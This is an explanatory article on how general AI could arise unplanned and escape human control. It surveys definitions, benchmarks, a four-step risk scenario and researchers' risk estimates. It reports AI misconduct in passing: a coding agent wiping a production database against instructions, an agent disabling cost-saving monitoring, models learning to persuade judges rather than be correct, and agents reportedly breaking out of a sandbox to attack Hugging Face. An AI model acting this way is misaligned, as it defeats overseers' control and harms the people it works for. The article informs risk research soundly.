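# Loss of control over an accidentally created general intelligence

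## What is meant by accidental general intelligence and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, including tasks it wasn't specifically built for. Several companies are trying to make one. Some AI researchers and developers fear that such a system could emerge unplanned, or much sooner than planned, and that its developers would be unable to control it. Others consider this very unlikely, either because they doubt that AI will ever have the necessary abilities or because they expect developers to see the danger coming and stop it.

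Developers could create a general intelligence by accident because of the way they make AI. This worry sounds strange to anyone used to ordinary engineering, where programmers who set out to write a tax program do not end up with a flight simulator.

### How developers make a model

Programmers write the instructions that make up ordinary software, but nobody writes those of the model at the core of a modern AI system. The model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of small processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training consists of adjusting these weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes this process.

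Developers begin by choosing data, an objective and an amount of computing power. In the first stage, pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the network. For a language model, the objective is usually to predict the next fragment of text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the next one more accurate. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network forms internal patterns that help with the objective, but engineers do not choose them. In an image model, for example, early layers may learn to detect edges, which later layers combine into faces. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the weights further, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or mathematical solutions that a program confirms are correct.

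Developers do not specify a list of abilities at any point in this process. They find out what the model can do by testing it once it exists, and they keep finding out after release. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour, and that some abilities appear unexpectedly (researchers call these emergent). Performance in tests before release is also an unreliable guide to how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that as models improve, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

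What a model can do also depends on the software around it. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers build one by surrounding a model with other programs, called scaffolding, that let it keep notes, run code and act on the results. The same model that answers questions in a chat window can buy a plane ticket or rewrite a company's software when it runs inside an agent. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can carry out a foolish idea without a person's help.

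### What counts as general intelligence

Whether AGI has already arrived depends heavily on the definition. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition requires evidence about how much work a system can take over. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A system could meet OpenAI's definition but not this one if the tasks it was bad at were ones that few people are paid to do.

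*A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard and draws on the test batteries that psychologists use on people. It divides intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each, and a system must score all 100 to count as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5's abilities are very uneven, although its total suggests a system a little over halfway to AGI. It got full or nearly full marks for reading, writing and mathematics, but zero for storing long-term memories, which a person needs to remember last week.

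François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, rejects performance altogether as a measure of intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills on tasks that are new to it. A system that had practised every task but learned nothing new would do badly by this standard, however impressive its output.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against each family of definitions. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under the psychological batteries, Chollet's test of learning, or a Google DeepMind scale that put the leading language models at its first level, "Emerging AGI". Under the economic definition, the claim could not be decided for lack of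 evidence about replaced labour. One researcher chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, so the findings have had no independent check, but the disagreement he describes is visible in the definitions themselves.

His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and some of it is out of date. In 2025 the best competition entry on Chollet's benchmark solved 24 per cent of a private set of puzzles that people find easy. The 2026 version, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent into a game-like environment without instructions, and the agent must work out the rules and the aim. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard version of the test and 99.9 per cent with a custom set-up that let it retain its reasoning between moves. Researchers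 use the term elicitation for drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. Here, the same model gained 37 points from a change in the surrounding software. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the test environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the world.

OpenAI's position on whether Astra was AGI was unclear. Its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", but Goldstuck, in *AI is now superior to humans*, pointed out that the launch page made no such declaration. Asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman answered that the term, which had legal weight under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, no longer had any contractual effect, and he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*,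 concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said something similar a few days earlier.

### Three ways to arrive by accident

Unplanned AGI covers three quite different accidents. Developers may create general intelligence without intending to, at a time they did not expect, or without recognising it when it arrives.

In the purest case of accidental AGI, nobody was trying to build it. A company wants a better translation service or coding assistant, trains a larger model to get one, and ends up with a system whose abilities extend to nearly everything. This is possible because training produces abilities that no one asked for. The industry as a whole, however, has not fit this description for a long time. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 count of 45 active AGI projects.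 OpenAI has written AGI into its Charter, and leading companies now pursue it openly.

A company that is trying to build AGI can also create it by accident, if it arrives sooner than expected. Suppose a company expects to reach AGI in four years and has planned its safety research, security and staffing to be ready by then. If the next training run produces AGI, the company will have it before these preparations are complete. The system may be the same as the one the company planned, with only the timing accidental. How bad the accident is depends on how much of the safety work the company had left for later.

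AGI could also arrive without anyone recognising it. People often confuse two ways this could happen. Developers may know what a model can do but disagree about whether to call it AGI. That disagreement is only about terminology, and by itself it endangers no one. Alternatively, the developers' tests may miss an ability that the model has. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how easily that could happen, because someone who had run only the standard version would have rated Astra well below human testers. Brockman suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. If the model's developers expect to date AGI in retrospect, they are not counting on a clear signal when it arrives.

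Because the leading developers are trying to build AGI, most of the present concern is that it will arrive early or go unrecognised. Both can easily happen together, since a company is unlikely to look hard for something it does not expect for years.

### What it means to lose control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system and have no clear way to regain that ability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares existing definitions and finds that the two with the broadest backing differ on whether the last condition is required. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The *Playbook* gives the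 example of a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The European wording arguably covers this case because the user failed to direct the system, but the Safety Report's wording does not, because people easily regained control.

Readers who see "loss of control" in a law or headline therefore need to check which version is meant. A bill introduced in 2025 by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a broader definition than either version, covering any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

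The Safety Report also distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive form, people hand over more and more decisions because the system is convenient, or because their competitors have done so, until nobody is in a position to check or reverse what it decides. For example, a bank might have let software approve its loans for ten years. The staff who once judged applications have left, the software's reasoning has become too intricate to follow, and although the off switch still works, using it would close the bank. In the active form, the system behaves in ways that get round human oversight. An agent told to cut a firm's computing bill might switch off the monitoring program because it costs money, leaving nobody able to notice what the agent did next. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026)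 adds that the active form can result from deliberate design as well as from unintended behaviour. The fear about accidental AGI concerns active loss of control that nobody designed, though a society that had already drifted into the passive form would find it much harder to shut the system down.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of damage, which they place on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

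- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. The deleted database fits here.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can stop it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. An example would be an agent that manages part of an electricity grid and sets off blackouts which engineers need weeks to bring to an end.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent; their example is human extinction. Daily life offers no real counterpart. The nearest is the loss of a species such as the dodo, which no later effort has undone.

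They draw the line between deviation and the bounded degree at about 1.4 billion dollars of economic loss, adapted from a US government threshold for events of national importance. Only 12 of the 130 works they reviewed contained a loss-of-control scenario concrete enough for them to estimate its cost, and four of those ended in extinction. The lowest estimate was 30 billion dollars, so none of the scenarios falls in the lowest degree. They also used the same dollar estimate for both axes, so their graph cannot distinguish a brief catastrophe from a slow one. The three degrees are useful as vocabulary but would be a poor basis for estimating how common each kind is.

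Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, researchers trained AI systems on human feedback about their answers, and the systems became better at convincing the human judges that they were right without becoming right more often. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from a sound reward. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, so going for the coin and going to the spot looked identical during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

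Misalignment is distinct from loss of control. Uuk and colleagues argue that a system that robustly pursues its developers' aims will stay controllable, but that a misaligned one may also stay under control if the safety measures around it are good enough. For example, the coin-seeking agent was misaligned, but anyone could have switched it off.

### The four steps

The ideas behind this worry are older than the technology. Bengio and colleagues name Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener among the founders of computing who raised the loss of control. Good originated the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at a growing pace. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that a machine may act too quickly for people to step in before it has finished, so they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He was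 concerned with machines that people had built on purpose. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added the element of surprise in a 1993 essay. He suggested that the event that sets off the rise of superhuman intelligence would probably be unexpected, possibly even by the researchers involved.

For a long time this was discussed mainly in essays. In 2020, McLean and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed articles on the risks of AGI and found 16 that met their criteria, half of them philosophical discussions. One of the risks they drew from these articles was an AGI removing itself from its owners' control. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) drew on 86 documents and listed control among 13 kinds of large-scale risk, and the unpredictable course of AI development among the sources of risk. It did not assess how plausible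 they were. Since then, the European Code of Practice and a California statute have placed duties on developers that explicitly mention loss of control.

Put Vinge's surprise in front of Wiener's warning and the result is a scenario in four steps.

1. General ability arises unplanned: a training run, or new software around an existing model, produces it when the developers did not intend it or did not expect it yet.
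2. The developers do not notice in time to prepare.
3. The system acts against their intentions.
4. They cannot correct it, and no one else can either.

The steps are less rigid than the numbering suggests. Full generality may not be necessary for the rest to follow. Some researchers tie loss of control to machines that surpass human intelligence, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". For example, OpenAI classed Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", the first time one of its models had reached that level, while people were still arguing about whether Astra was AGI. Developers might also recognise in time what they had made and still fail to control it. The third step usually means misalignment, though Stix and colleagues point out that a malfunction in a sufficiently powerful and well-connected system could do similar harm. Much of the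 argument for the fourth step rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to stay switched on and gather resources.

The whole scenario can be no more likely than its least likely step. As an illustration, if each of the four steps has a 50 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of about 6 per cent, compared with about 66 per cent if each step has a 90 per cent chance. People who differ moderately about every step can therefore end up far apart on the whole scenario.

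Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others do not. Some of the doubters hold that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, so the scenario would fail at the start. Others accept that systems could develop them but expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour before it does lasting damage, so the second or fourth step would fail. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control in the strict sense of their definition. They based this judgement on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not account for an incident in the summer of 2026, when agents under development at OpenAI broke out of a restricted environment and attacked the software platform Hugging Face.

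## Surveys of AI researchers

None of the main surveys of AI researchers reports an estimate of how likely AGI is to arrive unplanned, or of how likely the whole scenario of accidental creation and loss of control is. Researchers have answered related questions, such as when machines will outperform people at everything, how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and what worries them most. Their answers show how common serious worry is in the profession, and some are relevant to single steps of the scenario.

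### The AI Impacts series

The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so they predate the models and incidents of 2026.

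For the latest round of its survey, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. It asked respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. In October 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the same question for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

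The mean is much higher than the median because a few very high answers pull it up. If nine researchers say 5 per cent and a tenth says 90, the median is 5 and the mean is 13.5. The median is therefore a better guide to what a typical respondent thinks, but people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so it stays the same for years and then jumps. Portfolio reports that 51 per cent of respondents in the latest round gave an answer of 10 per cent or more, counting all versions of the question together. If a few in every hundred had answered a little lower, the median would have dropped below 10, perhaps back to 5. The mean rose by only two points between the rounds, so opinion probably shifted less than the doubled median suggests.

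Researchers' estimates of the risk vary widely. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed the 2023 survey answers and found that the middle 90 per cent of researchers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. In the latest round, a quarter of respondents said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more, according to Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which goes too far, since most respondents rejected the view that the risk is nil. But they remain divided on whether the danger is remote or pressing.

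AI Impacts also asks researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a more demanding standard than most definitions of AGI. In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance of it by 2061. The date had hardly changed by 2022, but it fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one. When AI Impacts instead asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098, although the two events sound almost the same. Portfolio reports that the survey team is unsure why the forecasts are 56 years apart, though differences in definition and wording probably account for some of the gap.

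Worry about the risk has not led researchers to agree on what to do. When asked which speed of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent the current speed and 34 per cent slower. Support for more safety research was much broader, at 72 per cent.

### Questions about control, surprise and sudden progress

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, according to its *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the survey's methods. The first is the general question above. The second asks about the same outcome but specifies its cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds a 100-year limit to the general question.

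In 2023, the version of the question about control produced the highest answers. The 661 people who received it gave a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 19.4 per cent, while the other two versions both had a median of 5 per cent. This is the closest that any large survey has come to measuring the fear of losing control. The result is odd, because extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, which includes it. No respondent was individually inconsistent, because each saw only one version, but as a group they seem to have found extinction more believable when the question supplied a cause.

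The 10 per cent figure is thus a poor estimate of the risk, but it is good evidence that researchers do not find the idea of losing control far-fetched. The general figure is harder to interpret because it covers any cause. A researcher who expects AI to stay perfectly obedient but fears that terrorists will use it to design a virus might also answer 10 per cent.

Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a smaller Nordic poll, in which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI would, before 2050, cause human extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg, put the risk at between 60 and 80 per cent. Others called it low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said that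 nobody knows enough to make an estimate. Respondents to the larger surveys could not give this last answer because they had to enter a number.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers what the most advanced AI systems would be like in 2043. About 82 per cent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69 per cent that they would often behave in ways that surprise people. Neither trait has to be harmful. For example, a chess program that wins with a sacrifice no grandmaster had considered has found an unexpected way to achieve its goal without harming anyone.

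AI Impacts asked researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. In every round up to 2023, a majority of respondents gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly right. However, the question assumes that AI already does the research, so a researcher could accept the argument without expecting to be surprised by when AI becomes that capable.

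Interviews give a better idea of the reasoning behind such answers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about when it might happen, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. One of the most common concerns was that AI would speed up progress inside a company without outsiders knowing how far it had got. Because the sample was small and chosen by the interviewers, it is weak evidence of how common these views are in the profession as a whole.

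### What researchers say when nobody prompts them

Few AI researchers bring up extinction unprompted. *Visions, values, voices* (O'Donovan et al., 2025), a large British-led survey, asked AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. About 3 per cent of the 3,718 who answered, or roughly 110 people, named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a catastrophe just as permanent. Read alone, this survey would suggest that only a tiny minority of researchers share this fear, while the AI Impacts survey would suggest that half do.

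The two results are compatible because the questions measure different things. Homeowners asked what worries them most about their house will mention the damp, the mortgage and the neighbours, and very few will mention fire. But if asked how likely a fire is, they will all give a number, sometimes quite a high one, and most of them have insurance. Answers to an open question reflect what is uppermost in people's minds, which depends on how often they meet a problem as well as on how bad it would be. An open question also usually has room for only one answer, so a researcher who considers disinformation certain and extinction 10 per cent likely can reasonably name disinformation.

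Asking for a probability distorts the picture in the other direction, by overstating researchers' concern. The question implies that the risk of extinction is worth estimating, and people who had never thought about it will give a number to be helpful.

Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a poll of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews, a technology news site, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or higher. Asked to pick the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent chose malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and 28.2 per cent chose economic and political effects. Misaligned systems ranked below both. At least some of the researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or higher must therefore have been more worried about something other than misalignment,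 or have expected people to cause the catastrophe.

In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers were similarly more concerned about people misusing AI than about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Asked about developments over the next thirty years, 83 per cent said the spread of false information, for instance through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. That 46 per cent is still about fifteen times the proportion who volunteered existential risk in the British survey. Much of the difference must come from how the questions were asked, since the AI Impacts survey named the danger and the British survey left respondents to raise it themselves.

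### Other expert panels

The *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* reports a survey of 475 respondents for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Of these, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. If they are right, a company that only trains a larger version of its existing model is unlikely to create general intelligence by accident. They may still expect AGI to come from a new idea, which is harder to schedule than a larger training run. The survey also predates the models of 2026. In the Cybernews poll, more than half of the researchers still thought that AGI would take a technological breakthrough, while some thought it already existed. The two samples differ too much for the lower proportion to show a change of opinion.

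Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) to find out whether concern about AI risk is related to knowledge of safety research. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. About 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, which is central to the argument that an AI system might resist correction. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

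Sceptics might worry more if they read more, but people also read about what already worries them, and somebody who finds the whole subject silly has little reason to learn its vocabulary. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations. Separating them would require teaching the ideas to a random half of a group of experts and checking whether their opinions moved away from those of the other half.

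*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a much broader exercise by MIT researchers, used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. Its 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual. These results sound far more alarming than those from AI Impacts, but the threshold for a catastrophe was also far lower. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives it as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses (which Hurricane Katrina exceeded), or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation.

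One of the 24 risk categories was AI systems acquiring dangerous capabilities. It was among the five risks that the experts still gave a probability above 10 per cent when they assumed that developers and governments would take practical precautions. They also rated it among the most severe. However, only 21.6 per cent of the experts listed it among their three greatest concerns, slightly fewer than listed disinformation. The category covers capabilities that could do great harm in anyone's hands, whether or not the developers meant to create them, so it only partly overlaps with the fear of unplanned AGI.

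Nobody can check these numbers for decades, so the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks for precise predictions, many of them about the near future, and then scores them. It repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, this meant the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or some 800 million people. The panel put the chance at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

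These are conditional estimates, so the overall risk depends on how likely each speed is. LEAP had asked about that in an earlier round, but the indirect question caused confusion. The average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to events. The institute first presented this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, then corrected it in an update posted under *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The two differ because an expert who is certain that progress will be middling, and that a quarter of the panel will misjudge it, would give nearly the same answer as one who sees a one-in-four chance of progress so rapid that everybody agrees. Multiplying the 23 per cent by the 10 per cent would therefore give a meaningless result.

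The table lists the main results. In some rows the percentage is a probability that respondents gave, and in others it is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 published researchers in all; about 10% replied | Probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
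| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 of 2,778 published researchers; 15% replied | The same | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 661 of the same 2,778 | The same outcome, through human inability to control AI | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | 3,718 AI researchers; 4% replied to the survey | Greatest worry, in their own words | About 3% of respondents named existential risk |
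| AAAI panel, 2025 | 475 respondents | Will scaling current approaches yield AGI? | 76% of respondents said unlikely or very unlikely |
| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% of respondents agreed |
| MIT Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 experts from 37 countries | Probability of catastrophic harm within five years, for 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 of the risks |
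| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Forecasting panel | Probability that AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Probability of an AI catastrophe this century | Over 40% of respondents said 10% or more |

### Who answers and who does not

The most common objection to the AI Impacts figures is that most of the invited researchers didn't reply. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that many AI researchers aren't much concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered it differently. The response rate was 15 per cent for that survey and about 10 per cent for the next.

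In the worst case, everyone who ignored AI Impacts' latest invitation thinks the risk is zero. The about 760 people who gave an answer of 10 per cent or more would then make up only 4 per cent of the nearly 20,000 invited. This case is far-fetched, but the replies alone can't rule it out.

Grace offers several reasons to think that the survey did not mainly attract researchers who were already worried about AI. The 2023 invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, so researchers who dismissed the risk had no obvious reason to decline. AI Impacts also paid people to take part. Of those who started the survey, 95 per cent finished it, which suggests that few quit over the questions about extinction. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely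 to have taken part to raise an alarm, and their median estimate of the risk was also 5 per cent.

This last check is the most persuasive, and it rules out the idea that safety campaigners produced the result by replying in large numbers. It can't show what the majority who didn't reply think. Grace acknowledges that some researchers refuse on principle, because they dislike the attention such surveys bring to distant risks. Only a handful of people who declined in 2024 gave their reasons, so she has little evidence of how common this is. Not all the differences she could measure would have inflated the estimates of risk. People who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average, and those who did reply expected advanced AI sooner and gave higher estimates of risk.

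The same objection applies with more force to the British survey that found so little concern. According to AI Impacts, its response rate was 4 per cent, and its organisers excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires and reported no attempt to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge, since it runs a rival survey. Still, if too few replies are reason to dismiss the 10 per cent median, they are also reason to dismiss the British survey's 3 per cent.

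An event at Harvard University shows the effect of letting participants select themselves. The organisers put a slightly reworded version of the question to the audience, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent before the discussion began, three times the researchers' mean in 2023. People who choose to spend an evening at an event on this subject are not typical. Selection does not explain the whole gap, however, because the wording differed and the audience was asked more than two years later.

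According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts survey team thinks its sample probably underrepresents another group, the staff of the leading AI companies. The survey invites people who publish at certain venues, and these companies publish less and less of their research there. Their staff's views on unplanned AGI would be especially useful because they work with models that nobody else has seen.

Including more company researchers in the surveys would probably move the forecasts towards faster progress. The company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did, and Portfolio notes that the typical LEAP expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. It is less clear whether including them would also raise the estimates of risk. When AI Impacts compared industry with academia in 2023, the median risk estimate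 was at least 5 per cent in both groups, but the industry group included many people who had never worked on a frontier model. Company staff know more, but their careers and often their shares depend on what people believe about AI, so a survey of them alone would have its own bias.

### What the wording does to the answers

Van Erven has complained that the AI Impacts survey's scenarios are vague, because respondents must estimate the probability of a catastrophe without being told what kind of AI causes it, or how. Grace concedes part of this in the *FAQ*. She widened the question from extinction to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to include every outcome that would effectively end humanity's role, so nobody knows how much of the 10 per cent is for literal extinction. She suspects that the share is low, since some respondents wrote in that they had other outcomes in mind,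 and she warns that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

Newspapers that treat the question as one about extinction alone overstate how many researchers expect everyone to die. For studying loss of control, the broad wording is more useful than a narrow one, because it includes outcomes in which humanity survives but can never again overrule its machines. The question's vagueness about causes is a bigger problem. Two researchers who both answer 10 per cent may be thinking of different events, one of a war between states with AI weapons and the other of a system that escapes from a laboratory.

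People are also bad at expressing small probabilities. Grace describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, who gave respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before asking for answers in the form "1 in X". The resulting estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given in per cent. If that happened generally, the AI Impacts figures would be worthless. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen the effect only once, and that a person who means 0.0001 per cent would type 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that respondents who have thought hard about the subject would be expected to correct such an error, yet they give similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest. Her reply is convincing for answers of 10 per cent and above but weaker for the lowest ones, and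 she accepts that many of the zeros and ones would be better as tiny fractions.

Survey answers are also hard to interpret because respondents may differ in what they assume other people will do. One reader of Hanania's article observed that an optimistic forecast may already account for governments banning or restricting the technology in time. A person who says 2 per cent might mean that advanced AI is nearly harmless, or that it is so dangerous that people will stop it. Only the first meaning is a reason for less concern. The Harvard organisers tried to remove the ambiguity by adding a condition that AI development would continue "unimpeded", which may partly explain why their audience gave such high answers.

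### What the surveys imply about unplanned AGI

The answers on timing are most relevant to accidents in which AGI arrives earlier than its developers expect. A forecast date is the midpoint of a wide range. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, the date that newspapers quoted, but also a 10 per cent chance by 2027. A developer who planned only for 2047 would be ignoring an arrival at least twenty years earlier, which the researchers considered a real possibility.

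The midpoint of the combined forecast moved about 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. This does not show that AGI is approaching at that rate, because the 2023 round also drew on six venues instead of two. But researchers whose estimate can shift that far in a year cannot be sure that AGI will not surprise them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that the 2023 date differed by more than 69 years between the two definitions of full automation. AGI could also come much later than expected, or never.

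Forecasts differ less on LEAP's more concrete questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports panel members' forecasts of when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Even for an event that is only a few years away and that anyone can check, the experts and superforecasters differed by two years, which is a long time for a company deciding when its safety work must be ready.

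The surveys contain much less information about AGI that nobody tried to build or that nobody recognises. Most respondents in 2023 expected AI to keep behaving in surprising ways. Both scenarios require surprising behaviour, but such behaviour is far more common than a surprising level of general intelligence.

The 10 per cent answer from 2023 covers extinction or permanent disempowerment through loss of control over any advanced AI, whether or not its developers planned it. Anyone who accepts that figure must therefore put the chance of the same outcome from unplanned AGI alone at 10 per cent or less. How much less depends on how likely AGI is to arrive unplanned, which nobody asked about. The limit does not apply to milder cases. A researcher could have answered 1 per cent and still think it very likely that a system would escape its developers and do great damage before people stopped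 it, because that would not count as extinction or permanent disempowerment.

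## Statements from people who build AI

Staff of the leading AI companies have published their views in open letters, essays and resignation posts, and the surveys probably underrepresent them. Most of those who warn of losing control fear that AI will improve too fast for safety research to keep up. Few describe general intelligence arriving unexpectedly, and the best-known texts of 2026 all concern systems that companies are building deliberately.

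The risk of developing AGI too quickly is easy to confuse with the risk of creating it unexpectedly. A company could know to the month when its AGI would be ready and still not finish its safety research in time. Misuse is a separate risk because it involves no loss of control over the system, as when a model obeys a terrorist who asks for help with a virus.

### Letters from 2023 to 2025

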